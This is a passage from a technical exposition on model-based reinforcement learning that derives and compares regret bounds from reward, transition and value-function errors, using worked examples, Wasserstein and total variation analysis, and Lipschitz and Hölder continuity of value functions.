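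### A process in which all three errors do their worst

The agent can lose as much as the combined bound allows only if all three errors lower the estimate for the best action and raise it for an inferior one, and the inferior action brings the agent back to the same decision. Four states are enough to meet these conditions. Let γ = 0.9, ε_r = 0.1, L* = 2, ε_W = 0.05 and ε_V = 0.5.

The agent starts in state x. Action a gives a reward of 2 and leads to state y, which gives a reward of 2 at every step forever and so has value 20. Action b gives a reward of 0.72 and leaves the agent in x. Taking a immediately is optimal and has value 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20.

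Two other states, x' and y', also give a fixed reward forever and have values 20.1 and 19.9. The model predicts these states, but the agent never reaches them. State x' is 0.05 from x and y' is 0.05 from y, while the two pairs are one unit apart. The values within each pair differ by 0.1, so L* = 0.1/0.05 = 2.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | 0.72 |
| Estimated reward | 1.9 | 0.82 |
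| True next state and its V* | y, 20 | x, 20 |
| Predicted next state and its V* | y', 19.9 | x', 20.1 |
| V̂ of the predicted state | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Q* | 20 | 18.72 |
| q̂ | 19.36 | 19.36 |

The two actions tie, so a greedy agent may always choose b. Its return is then 0.72/(1 − 0.9) = 7.2 and its regret is 12.8, which equals the bound, 20 × (0.1 + 0.09 + 0.45) = 12.8. If b's reward were 0.73 and the agent estimated it as 0.83, the agent would strictly prefer b and its regret would be 12.7.

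Of the 12.8, the reward error contributes 20 × 0.1 = 2, the transition error 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and the value error 20 × 0.45 = 9. These are shares of the worst case over all processes, and in this particular process correcting one error would reduce the regret by far more than its share. If the agent learned the true rewards, its estimates would be 19.46 for a and 19.26 for b, and its regret would be zero. In another process, where the reward for b was 0.92, an agent that knew the rewards but made the other two errors would still choose the wrong action, and its regret would be 10.8.

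V̂ could be exact in x and y, the only states that the agent can visit from x. V̂ would then change by 0.6 between x and x', which are 0.05 apart, so L̂ would be 12. With the value errors confined to x' and y', the L̂ split attributes 0.9 × 12 × 0.05 = 0.54 to the transitions and nothing to the value function, and the total is again 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64. An agent that checked V̂ against its own experience would find no errors, but it could still discover that the model predicts x' when the agent actually stays in x.

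The total variation version gives a larger bound for this process. The model assigns all the next-state probability to the wrong states, so δ = 1, and V* has a span of 0.2. The transition term is therefore 0.18 instead of 0.09, and the bound is 14.6.

### Reward and value errors that cancel

The bound adds the sizes of the errors, so it cannot benefit when one of them undoes another. For rewards and values this can happen in a systematic way. Let Φ be any function of the state, and suppose the agent has exact transitions but uses

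r̂(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s')] − Φ(s) and V̂(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s).

When the agent calculates q̂, the γE[Φ(s')] in the reward cancels the −γE[Φ(s')] from the value function. What remains is

q̂(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The offset is the same for every action in a state, so the regret is zero, however large Φ may be.

If Φ(good) = 10 and Φ(worn) = 0, V̂ is −4.655 for a good machine and 4.310 for a worn one.

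| State and action | r | r̂ | Q* | q̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, keep | 1 | −4.5 | 5.345 | −4.655 |
| good, replace | −0.5 | −1.5 | 4.310 | −5.690 |
| worn, keep | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.079 | 4.079 |
| worn, replace | −0.5 | 8.5 | 4.310 | 4.310 |

The owner believes that replacing a worn machine earns 8.5 and that keeping a good one costs 4.5. The errors are large, with ε_r = 9 for rewards and ε_V = 10 for values, so the regret bound is 20 × (9 + 9) = 360. The owner still keeps a good machine and replaces a worn one, which is optimal, and no policy for this machine loses more than 10.3.

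Correcting only the value estimate would increase regret. An owner who kept the distorted rewards but learned the exact V* would value keeping a good machine at −0.155 and replacing it at 3.310. This owner would replace the machine at every step, paying 0.5 each time. Regret from a good machine would rise from zero to 5.345 + 5 ≈ 10.3, the maximum possible, even though the bound would fall from 360 to 180.

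Such matching errors can arise in practice from potential-based reward shaping, in which designers add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the rewards, often to speed up learning. An agent that solves the Bellman equation with the shaped rewards obtains exactly V* − Φ. These values are correct for the shaped rewards but differ from the optimal values for the original rewards by Φ.

Shaping lowers the value of every policy in state s by the same Φ(s), so it doesn't change regret. We can therefore measure ε_r against the shaped rewards and ε_V against V* − Φ, using whichever Φ gives the smallest bound. In the example, both errors become zero. When the transitions are also wrong, L* becomes the Lipschitz constant of V* − Φ, so a suitable Φ can reduce the transition term in exchange for a larger reward error.

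*Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) similarly trades mismatch in the costs against mismatch in the transitions, by rescaling the costs and shifting them by a constant. Its examples show that this trade can tighten the usual bounds.

### Transition errors that leave expected values unchanged

An inaccurate model can also do no harm if the expected value of the next state is still correct. Suppose an action always takes a robot to position 3, but its model predicts positions 2 and 4 with equal probability. The Wasserstein error is 1. If V* is twice the position, the expected value is 6 under both the true transition and the model, even though γL*ε_W is 1.8 at γ = 0.9. If V* is the square of the position, the true value is 9 and the model's expected value is 10.

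We can remove this slack by replacing L*ε_W in the bound with the largest difference between PV* and P̂V* over states and actions. The paper on robustness keeps both measures because the direct difference is tighter and better suited to statistical analysis, while the Wasserstein distance is easier to interpret. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári point out that a learned model has to be accurate for only one value function, which they consider an often overlooked advantage of learning a model. In their theorem, that function is the model's own optimal value function, so the agent can calculate it.

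Value-aware model learning, which Farahmand and co-workers proposed in 2017, turns this observation into a training method. Most methods fit a model by maximum likelihood, making the observed next states as probable as possible. *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates the drawback of this with a value function that is the same in every state. Any model would then be good enough, but a likelihood method would still use data to learn the transitions in detail. Rawat makes the same objection to models that learn to reconstruct camera images when the images are full of detail unrelated to reward.

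A value-aware method trains the model to make P̂V close to PV. This is difficult because V* is unknown while the model is still learning, but there are two common ways around the problem.

One option is to choose a class of functions that should contain V* and minimise the largest error over that class. If the class consists of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, the largest error for a given state and action is exactly L times the Wasserstein distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. Training on the Wasserstein distance is therefore value-aware learning for the worst-case function in the class. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, however, that bounded rewards do not ensure that the value function belongs to such a class.

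The other way is to use the agent's current V̂, as Farahmand's IterVAML (2018) does. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) notes that a model has zero error under this method exactly when it is value-equivalent for V̂, meaning it produces the same backups of V̂ as the true process. If PV̂ = P̂V̂ for every state and action, the transition term in the L̂ split vanishes and q̂ is the same as if the agent knew the true transitions. The bound then reduces to the one for reward and value errors alone. This holds only for the V̂ used in training, and the same model may give poor predictions once the agent updates its value function.

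Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, measured how much the location of an error can matter. In their grid world, an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Of the twelve numbers that describe the state, six matter for the task, such as the positions of the agent and the key, and the other six describe distractions. They made models with errors in chosen places by adding noise to the true transitions. A model with noise only in the distractions had a total prediction error of 0.151, and the agent reached the goal in 97% of attempts, as often as with a perfect model. A model with noise in the numbers that matter had nearly the same total error, 0.152, but the agent succeeded in only 37% of attempts.

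Over 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for error in the relevant numbers alone, weighted by their effect on V*. The design guarantees part of this result, because the planner used the exact V* and ignored the distractions, so noise in them could not change its choices. Still, total error was a poor predictor of success in this experiment even with everything else controlled.

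It also shows that relevance depends on the task. In a second version of the grid world, one of the former distractions determined which of two goals was safe, and the ranking of the models reversed even though their total errors were unchanged. Wang and colleagues knew which numbers mattered because they had built the environment. When they tried to estimate the weights from a learned model instead, they reported a negative result.

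## Measuring transition error and checking the Lipschitz assumption

In both splits of the action-value error, a transition error affects a greedy decision only through (P − P̂)V, where V is either V* or V̂.

A model that predicts the average next state correctly can still get this difference wrong. Asadi and colleagues tested agents in a grid world with two randomly moving ghosts, where the agent loses 1 whenever it shares a cell with a ghost. One of their models predicted only the average next state. Since the ghosts are equally likely to move in opposite directions, this model predicted that they would stand still, and the agent that planned with it did poorly. The value of a cell beside a ghost depends on the chance that the ghost steps into it, and the ghost's average position doesn't give that chance.

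An agent rarely knows V* well enough to calculate (P − P̂)V* directly. The standard bounds replace it with a measure of the model's error multiplied by a measure of how much the value function varies.

### Two bounds on the change in expected value

Both bounds appeared in the previous section. The total variation bound, which ignores distance, is

|(P − P̂)V| ≤ δ × span(V).

The Wasserstein bound, which takes distance into account, is

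|(P − P̂)V| ≤ Lε_W.

The Wasserstein bound is the tightest possible given only L and ε_W because, by Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, some function with Lipschitz constant L always attains it. If the model predicts every next state slightly too far to the right, that function is a line with slope L. The total variation bound is exact when V takes its highest value wherever the model puts too much probability and its lowest wherever it puts too little.

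Bozkurt and colleagues derive both bounds from one inequality. They choose a family of test functions and define the distance between two distributions as the largest difference in expected value over that family. For any other function V, the difference in its expected value is at most this distance times the smallest factor V must be divided by to belong to the family. Functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 give the Wasserstein bound, and functions with a limited span give the total variation bound.

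Total variation is also a special case of the Wasserstein distance, the one where every two different states are exactly 1 apart. The Wasserstein distance is then the amount of probability that has to move, so ε_W = δ. The Lipschitz constant of V under this distance is its span. Choosing between the two bounds therefore means choosing a distance between states.

### How far apart the bounds can be

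Suppose a process is deterministic and its model predicts a next state 0.01 away from the true one. Suppose also that V has Lipschitz constant L = 5 and a span of 100. The model puts all the probability on the wrong state, so δ = 1 and the total variation bound is 100. The Wasserstein bound is 5 × 0.01 = 0.05. At γ = 0.99, the regret bound multiplies each by 2γ/(1 − γ) = 198, which gives 19,800 for total variation and 9.9 for Wasserstein. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the total variation bound on regret is useless here.

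Noise in the transitions narrows the gap between the two bounds. Suppose the next state follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model's predicted mean is off by 0.01. The true and predicted distributions now overlap almost completely, so δ falls to 0.04 and the total variation bound falls to 4, while the Wasserstein bound stays at 0.05.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, matters because maximum-likelihood training minimises it. Asadi and colleagues show that it is infinite in their example of a slightly shifted model. When it is finite, Pinsker's inequality shows that δ is at most the square root of half the divergence, so a divergence of 0.02 in every state and action guarantees δ ≤ 0.1. Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use total variation for stochastic models for this reason.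 For deterministic models, they use the distance between predicted and true next states, which engineers usually reduce when fitting such models. This distance equals the Wasserstein distance because all the probability moves from one point to another.

The Wasserstein bound can be useful even when the model leaves out all noise. Control engineers often use certainty equivalence, which replaces random disturbances with their average and solves the resulting deterministic problem. Bozkurt and colleagues note that if the average is zero, the Wasserstein error equals the average size of the noise, so the expected value changes by at most L times that size. For L = 5 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, this limit is 0.04, while δ = 1. The bound can still be loose, because the certainty-equivalent policy is optimal in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

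Total variation gives the better bound for rare, large errors. Suppose L is 5, the span is 100, and a model is exact except that it predicts, with probability 0.001, a state 1,000 units away. The Wasserstein error is 1, which gives a bound of 5, while the total variation bound is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. If the model is also off by 0.01 the rest of the time, the total variation bound rises to 100 and the Wasserstein bound to 5.05. We can get a tighter bound by using, for each pair of states, the smaller of the span and L times their distance, since their values cannot differ by more than either. The small error then contributes 0.05 and the rare one 0.1, for a total of 0.15.

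These comparisons assume that nearby states have similar values. Asadi and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters by generating 100,000 random ten-state processes, along with a random model of each, and comparing the error in each model with the error in the values it produced. Wasserstein error tracked value error better than total variation or KL divergence did when each state's reward was its index, so that neighbouring states had similar rewards, but not when the rewards were random.

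In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) recommend Wasserstein distances for continuous or high-dimensional states, partly because they are more robust to estimation noise. They also describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A model that ignores the static scores poorly on the KL divergence between true and predicted trajectories, even though it gives every policy its correct value. A Wasserstein distance would also penalise this model if the underlying distance between states included the screen's pixels, but would be zero if those pixels were left out.

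### The horizon factor inside the span

The total variation bound on regret contains a second horizon factor that is easy to overlook. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, values lie between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ), and the span of V* can be that large. The transition term in the regret bound is then

2γδR_max/(1 − γ)².

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from repeating the mistake, and the other from how much a single transition can cost.

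Regret can grow this fast. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step whether it is careful or careless, but each careless step has probability 0.002 of breaking its equipment for good, after which it earns nothing. Its value function is exact, but its model omits this risk, so δ = 0.002. The two actions then have equal estimated value, so the agent may always choose to be careless.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
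|---|---|---|
| Value of always being careful | 10 | 100 |
| Value of always being careless | 9.82 | 83.5 |
| Regret | 0.18 | 16.5 |
| Total variation bound | 0.36 | 39.6 |

The horizon is ten times longer in the second column, but regret is over 90 times larger. About half of each bound allows for an equally large error in the value of the careful action, which this model predicts correctly.

The span is much smaller when the agent can recover quickly from bad states. If it can reach the best state from any other within k steps, it loses at most R_max per step on the way, so the span of V* is at most kR_max, whatever the discount factor. The owner from the earlier sections can replace a worn machine in one step and has rewards with a range of 1.5, so the span of V* is at most 1.5. Its exact value is 1.034. Dividing the range by 1 − γ would give a bound of 15.

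The Lipschitz constant L may include a similar factor. Fan and Ramadge compare two published bounds on the error in a fixed policy's predicted return. One uses total variation and grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while the other uses L and appears to grow only with 1/(1 − γ). They warn that the second is not necessarily better, because L can itself be of order 1/(1 − γ).

### When V* has a finite Lipschitz constant

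The usual way to bound L* is to assume that rewards and transitions vary smoothly. Let L_r be the Lipschitz constant of the reward for each fixed action. Let L_P be the corresponding constant for transitions, so that taking the same action in two states a distance d apart gives next-state distributions at most L_P × d apart in Wasserstein distance. An action that moves a robot one metre to the right from any position has L_P = 1. An action brings nearby states closer together when L_P is below 1 and can drive them apart when L_P is above 1.

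If γL_P is below 1, then

L* ≤ L_r/(1 − γL_P).

The proof follows value iteration, which starts from V₀ = 0 and applies one Bellman backup after another. Suppose V_n has constant L_n. Between two states a distance d apart, the reward for any action changes by at most L_r × d. The expected value of V_n at the next state changes by at most L_n × L_P × d, by the Wasserstein bound. The backed-up value of each action therefore has a constant of at most L_r + γL_P L_n. Taking the best action in each state does not increase this constant, so

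L_{n+1} ≤ L_r + γL_P L_n.

Starting from L₀ = 0, the recursion gives L_r × (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + …), which sums to L_r/(1 − γL_P). Since V_n converges to V*, the same bound holds for V*. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) uses this recursion for agents that evaluate costs with a risk measure. Asadi and colleagues prove the result for several backups besides the maximum, including one that averages over actions.

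*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* calls a process that satisfies these conditions Wasserstein regular. The conditions do not restrict the policy, so they can hold even when an optimal policy switches abruptly from one action to another, as it often does. V* can be smooth across such a switch because the two actions have equal values there.

The following table gives the limit on L* for L_r = 1.

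| L_P | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 9.17 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.05 | 18.2 | no limit |
| 1.2 | no limit | no limit |

When L_P is below 1, the constant stays below L_r/(1 − L_P) for every discount factor γ < 1. When L_P = 1, the constant is L_r/(1 − γ), which reintroduces the second horizon factor, 1/(1 − γ).

For the owner's machine, the reward for keeping it falls by 0.8 when it wears out, and replacement costs the same in either state, so L_r = 0.8. Keeping a good machine makes it worn with probability one half, and keeping a worn one leaves it worn. These distributions are 0.5 apart, so L_P = 0.5. The bound on L* is therefore 0.8/(1 − 0.45) = 1.455, compared with a true value of 1.034. If the owner could never replace the machine, its value would be 3.455 when good and 2 when worn, and the difference would equal the bound. The option to replace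 it makes the difference smaller.

Substituting the limit on L* into the combined bound gives a transition term of

2γL_rε_W/[(1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)].

Regret can equal the bound, as in the case of a robot on an unbounded line whose reward is its position. Action a moves the robot 0.01 to the right, and action b moves it 0.01 to the left. The model predicts that neither action moves it, so ε_W = 0.01 and the two actions tie even if V̂ is exact. A greedy policy may therefore always choose b, which gives a regret of 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. Both figures equal the bound with L_r = L_P = 1.

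Asadi and colleagues obtain an expression of the same form for a different quantity, the error in predicted value when the agent has no choices to make. If the model's Wasserstein error is at most Δ in every state, the predicted value is wrong by at most

γL_rΔ/[(1 − γ)(1 − γK)],

where K is the smaller of the Lipschitz constants of the true transitions and the model. Their proof adds up the discounted errors in reward as the predicted trajectory drifts away from the true one. The regret term is twice as large because it compares two actions.

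The value bound is exact when transitions and rewards are linear and the model adds a constant drift Δ at every step. With L_r = K = 1, Δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the predicted value is too high by 0.9 in every state. If the drift were the same for every action, a greedy agent would therefore still rank its actions correctly and have no regret.

Since K is the smaller of the two constants, a smooth model is enough to keep this bound finite. Asadi and colleagues tested whether smoothness helps on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They trained neural-network models with different limits on the size of the weights, trained policies in those models, and ran the policies on the real tasks. An intermediate limit worked best, which fits the theory, since a loose limit lets errors grow and a very tight one prevents the network from fitting the true dynamics.

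### A smooth V* without smooth transitions

The condition γL_P < 1 is sufficient but not necessary. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives an example in which states and actions are both numbers between 0 and 1. The agent moves to 1 if the action is larger than the state, moves to 0 if it is smaller, and stays where it is if they are equal. A tiny change in the state can therefore switch the next state between 0 and 1. Yet the agent can reach 1 from any state by choosing action 1, so the highest probability of reaching 1 is the same in every state.

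An agent's ability to correct its position can have a similar effect. Let s' = 2s + a, where the agent chooses any number a, and let the reward be −|s| − |a|. Taking the same action in two states doubles the distance between them, so γL_P = 1.8 at γ = 0.9. But from two states a distance d apart, the agent can reach the same next state by choosing actions that differ by 2d. The rewards then differ by at most d because of the states and 2d because of the actions, so L* is at most 3 at any discount factor.

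That argument fails if the force is limited. With a between −1 and 1, an agent at s = 1 can barely hold its position. If it starts slightly further out, its distance from that point doubles at every step even at full force. Fan and Ramadge argue that value functions are unlikely to be Lipschitz in general because of such boundaries between stability and instability. Their example is a robot that may fall over after a small push to its leg and then collect negative rewards for a long time.

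### When small differences keep growing

The effect is easy to calculate on a circle of circumference 1. Each step doubles the position and removes whole turns, so points 0.001 apart are 0.002 apart after one step and 0.004 after two, and L_P is 2. At γ = 0.9, γL_P is 1.8, and the sum 1 + 1.8 + 1.8² + … diverges. Let the reward be the distance from the point 0, and suppose there is only one action, so V* is the value of following the process.

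For a state s just past 0, the Bellman equation is

V*(s) = s + 0.9V*(2s).

The first term is tiny, so halving the distance from 0 reduces the value by only about 10%. V* is 0 at the point 0, but 1.84 at a distance of 0.01 and 1.66 at 0.005. The slopes measured from 0 are therefore 184 and 332, and they keep rising as the distance shrinks. This means V* has no finite Lipschitz constant, although it is continuous.

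It satisfies a weaker condition called Hölder continuity, which requires that

|V(s) − V(s')| ≤ A × d^β

for some constant A and an exponent β between 0 and 1, where d is the distance between the states. An exponent of 1 gives the Lipschitz condition. On the circle, halving d has to multiply the difference by 0.9, so 2^(−β) = 0.9 and β = 0.152. An error of 0.01 in the predicted state then enters the bound as 0.01^0.152, or about 0.5, before multiplying by A. Reducing the error a hundredfold only halves this figure again, to 0.25.

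Harder and Peitz (2024), in *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, prove the general version for a fixed policy. If distances grow by a factor of at most L_P per step and γL_P is above 1, the exponent is

β = ln(1/γ)/ln L_P.

The proof follows two trajectories until they are as far apart as the state space allows, then assumes they stay that far apart. On the circle, a gap of 0.01 reaches the maximum distance of 0.5 after 5.6 doublings, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of a reward only to 0.55. The resulting bound on the difference in value is 3.24, while the true difference is 1.84.

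The combined bound still holds under Hölder continuity if Aε_W^β replaces L*ε_W, because the average of d^β over pairs of states cannot exceed the average distance raised to the power β. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves that the value of a policy is always Hölder continuous when the process and the policy are both Lipschitz. The bound is therefore finite in that case, but it is nearly useless when β is very small.

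This can happen without chaotic motion. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) give an example in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. The state lies between −1 and 1, and the policy multiplies it by some θ above 1 at each step, clipping the result to that range. The cost is the distance from 0. For θ = 2 and γ = 0.9, the Hölder exponent at 0 is again 0.152, and they prove that no larger exponent is possible. Their theory uses the long-run rate at which trajectories separate, so a process that pushes states apart in one step and back together in the next can still have a Lipschitz value function. They also estimate Hölder exponents from samples to detect when a training objective is too rough for gradient-based methods.

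Randomness in the process can smooth V*. Harder and Peitz give a deterministic process whose value function has no slope at any point, and show that adding normal noise to the state at every step makes the value function differentiable, because the next value is then averaged over nearby states. In one dimension, their formula for the slope implies that the Lipschitz constant of V* is at most L_r + 0.4γ × span/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With L_r = 1, γ = 0.9, a span of 3 and σ = 0.01, this is about 109. V* is then Lipschitz, but the bound still allows a position error of 0.01 to change the expected value by about 1.

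### When the value jumps

V* may change abruptly at the edge of a cliff, or when a robot's foot makes or loses contact with the ground. The robot described earlier was near a ledge at 1.01 metres, where the value fell from 10 to 0. No Hölder exponent describes this drop, because two states on opposite sides of the ledge differ in value by 10 however close they are.

A smooth V̂ has nearly equal values just before and just after the ledge, so it must be wrong by at least half the jump on one side. Here ε_V is at least 5, which adds at least 90 to the regret bound at γ = 0.9, nine times the whole range of values. A V̂ that also jumps can be more accurate, but it has no finite L̂ and must jump in exactly the right place. If it drops at 1.02 metres instead of 1.01, it is wrong by 10 in the centimetre between them.

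### Checking the assumption

The first step is to choose a distance between states that reflects how similar their futures are. For example, an angle of 359 degrees should be close to one of 1 degree, and a position just inside a closed door should be far from one just outside. Bisimulation metrics, which Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced for finite processes in 2004, define the distance from differences in rewards and next-state distributions. With suitable weights, V* has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under such a metric, but calculating the metric requires the true rewards and transitions.

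The bound Lε_W depends on how the distance weights different quantities, but not on the distance's overall scale. Converting the whole distance from metres to centimetres multiplies ε_W by 100 and divides L by 100, so Lε_W stays the same. To see the effect of the weights, suppose V* is 10 times a robot's position plus 0.1 times its velocity, and the model is wrong by 0.01 in position and 1 in velocity. If the distance is the sum of the differences in position and velocity, L = 10, ε_W = 1.01 and the bound is 10.1. Multiplying the velocity difference by 0.01 in that sum leaves L at 10 but lowers ε_W to 0.02 and the bound to 0.2, which is the largest change in value that these errors can cause.

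The next step is to measure the slope of V̂ between pairs of states. The most relevant pairs are each true next state and the model's prediction of it, since the transition term compares their values. The steepest slope in a sample is a lower bound on L̂. For a neural network, Asadi and colleagues get an upper bound by multiplying the Lipschitz constants of its layers. Layers with constants 4, 3 and 2 give an upper bound of 24, although the true constant may be much smaller.

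A smooth V̂ does not show that V* is smooth, because an ordinary neural network has a finite Lipschitz constant even when it approximates a jump. If a simulator is available, a better test is to run one policy from pairs of nearby starting states and see how the difference in average return shrinks with distance. For a Lipschitz function, the largest difference should fall about tenfold when the distance falls tenfold. If the difference scales as distance to the power 0.152, it falls by a factor of only 1.4, and across a jump it does not fall at all. This tests the value of that policy, so a jump may come from the policy switching actions and be absent from V*.

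If the test finds a jump, we can divide the state space there and use the Wasserstein bound within each part. Suppose V* has a Lipschitz constant of 2 per metre on each side of the ledge, and the model's prediction is off by 2 centimetres. The error in expected value is at most 0.04 when the true and predicted states are on the same side. When they are on opposite sides, we have to use total variation, which gives a bound of 10 for deterministic transitions. If the landing point has normal noise with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, δ is at most 0.16 and the error is at most 1.6.

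A bound based on the worst state would still apply the larger figure everywhere. With deterministic transitions, exact rewards and an exact V̂, that bound would be 180 at γ = 0.9. The performance difference identity gives a tighter bound because it weights the loss at each state by how often the agent visits that state. Suppose only 1% of the agent's discounted steps are at states where an action's true and predicted landing points can fall on opposite sides of the ledge. If rewards are never negative, a decision at one of these states loses at most 10, and a decision elsewhere loses at most 2 × 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.072. The average loss is then at most about 0.171, and dividing by 1 − γ bounds the regret at about 1.71.

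## When the value function is computed from the learned model

When an agent computes V̂ by planning exactly in its learned model, all error in V̂ comes from the model's reward and transition errors, so we can bound the agent's regret in terms of those errors alone. V̂ is the model's optimal value function and π̂ is the model's optimal policy, so V̂(s) is the value π̂ would have from state s if the model were correct.

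### Inserting the value error into the combined bound

In each state, V* is the largest of the Q* values and V̂ is the largest of the q̂ values. Two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference between matching entries, so ε_V is at most the action-value error. The combined bound limits that error to e + γε_V, where e = ε_r + γL*ε_W. Therefore

ε_V ≤ e + γε_V, which gives ε_V ≤ e/(1 − γ).

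*Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning From Data, and Sample Complexity* proves its theorem on optimal values this way. At γ = 0.9, a model that overstates every reward by 0.1 reaches the limit, because all its values are too high by 1.

Using e/(1 − γ) for ε_V in the combined bound gives 2(e + γe/(1 − γ))/(1 − γ), which simplifies to

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2(ε_r + γL*ε_W)/(1 − γ)².

Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound of the same form. One horizon factor appears because small errors add up in V̂ over the planned future, and the other appears because the agent may repeat the resulting mistake at every step.

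For the owner's machine, e is 0.193, so ε_V can be at most 1.93 but is actually 0.68. The regret bound is 38.6, but no policy for this machine has regret above 10.3, and the policy the owner gets by planning in the learned model has zero regret.

The bound is this loose partly because the combined bound holds for any function V̂ within ε_V of V*. Here V̂ is also the value of π̂ in the model, a fact the proof has not used.

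### Comparing the value functions directly

We can use it by splitting the regret at V̂:

V* − V^π̂ = (V* − V̂) + (V̂ − V^π̂).

The second bracket compares the value of π̂ in the model with its true value. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives, for the action that π̂ picks in s,

V̂(s) − V^π̂(s) = (r̂ − r) + γ(P̂ − P)V̂ + γ E[V̂(s') − V^π̂(s')],

with s' drawn from the true transitions. The first two terms are at most ε_r + γL̂ε_W, where L̂ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's value function. The last term is the same difference one step later, so expanding it repeatedly gives a discounted sum of one-step errors, which is at most (ε_r + γL̂ε_W)/(1 − γ).

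The first bracket has the same limit. An optimal action a* need not be the best one in the model, so V̂(s) is at least r̂(s, a*) + γP̂V̂. Subtracting this from the Bellman equation for V* gives

V*(s) − V̂(s) ≤ (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γ E[V*(s') − V̂(s')],

which expands in the same way. Adding the two limits gives

V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2(ε_r + γL̂ε_W)/(1 − γ).

This bound has one horizon factor fewer. For the machine, L̂ is 1.103 and the bound is 3.99 instead of 38.6.

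The two expansions also show that regret is at most the model's underestimates along the optimal policy's path plus its overestimates along π̂'s path. An owner who starts with a good machine and acts optimally spends 6.90 effective steps with a good machine. The model overestimates each of these steps by 0.099, so V̂(good) is about 0.68 too high. But π̂ is the optimal policy here, so the same overestimate enters the two sums with opposite signs and the regret is zero.

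When the rewards are exact, we can replace L̂ε_W with the largest difference between PV̂ and P̂V̂. This checks the model only against its own value function, which is safe here because if PV̂ = P̂V̂ for every state and action, V̂ solves the true Bellman equation as well as the model's. The true equation has only one solution, so V̂ = V* and π̂ is optimal. This answers Ávila Pires and Szepesvári's question of whether such a check is "a self-fulfilling prophecy, prone to failure".

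Bozkurt and colleagues consider the form with V̂ more useful in practice, because the planner has already computed V̂. They regard the form with V* as a theoretical bound, useful for questions such as how much data a learning algorithm needs.

L̂ may contain the missing horizon factor. In the earlier example of the robot on an unbounded line, the reward is the position and the model misses movements of 0.01. The model's value function is therefore the position divided by 1 − γ, so L̂ is 10 at γ = 0.9. The bound is then 2 × 0.9 × 10 × 0.01/0.1 = 1.8, which equals the regret of a robot that always moves left. At γ = 0.99, the bound and the regret are both 198. Regret therefore grows roughly with the square of the horizon, even though the formula has only one explicit horizon factor.

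L̂ stays small if the model is smooth enough. The recursion that bounded L* also applies to the model, so L̂ is at most L_r̂/(1 − γL_P̂), where L_r̂ and L_P̂ are the Lipschitz constants of the learned rewards and transitions. For example, if L_P̂ = 0.5, the model brings nearby states closer together, L̂ is below 2L_r̂ at every discount factor, and regret grows with only one factor of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

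### A smooth V* does not remove the second factor

The bound cannot use L* with only a single horizon factor. Such a bound would be convenient because L* depends only on the true problem, but the following process is a counterexample. Its V* is zero everywhere, so L* is also zero.

Let γ = 0.9 and ε_r = 0.01. In state x, action a leads to a state g, where the agent stays and earns nothing. Action b has reward −0.2 and leaves the agent in x. The model wrongly predicts that b leads to a state h, where the true reward is also always zero. It overstates the reward in h by 0.01 at every step and understates the reward in g by the same amount, so V̂(h) = 0.1 and V̂(g) = −0.1. Its reward for each action in x is also off by 0.01.

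| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −0.2 |
| Estimated reward | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| True next state and its V* | g, 0 | x, 0 |
| Predicted next state and its V̂ | g, −0.1 | h, 0.1 |
| Q* | 0 | −0.2 |
| q̂ | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The actions tie, so the agent may choose b. It expects to take one loss and then collect small rewards in h, but it stays in x and chooses b again at every step. Its regret is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0, which equals 2ε_r/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is ten times longer, the actions tie when the immediate loss from b is 2, and the regret is 200, which is 100 times larger.

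The reward and transition errors are harmful here only in combination. If the transitions were exact, the direct comparison would limit regret to 2ε_r/(1 − γ) = 0.2, and the agent would in fact exit at once. If the rewards were exact, V̂ would be zero everywhere, b would look 0.2 worse than a, and the agent would again exit. With both errors, the model wrongly predicts a transition to a state whose estimated value includes ten steps of reward error.

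A theorem of Ávila Pires and Szepesvári helps explain why L* is not enough. It compares the value functions by following the model's transitions, so the transition errors act on V* and V^π̂ instead of V̂. A smooth V* controls the term involving V*, but V^π̂ can be much rougher than V*. In this process, V^π̂ is −2 at x and 0 at h, while V* is 0 at both.

We can also measure how much transition error it takes to bring in the second factor. Splitting V̂ into V* and V̂ − V* gives

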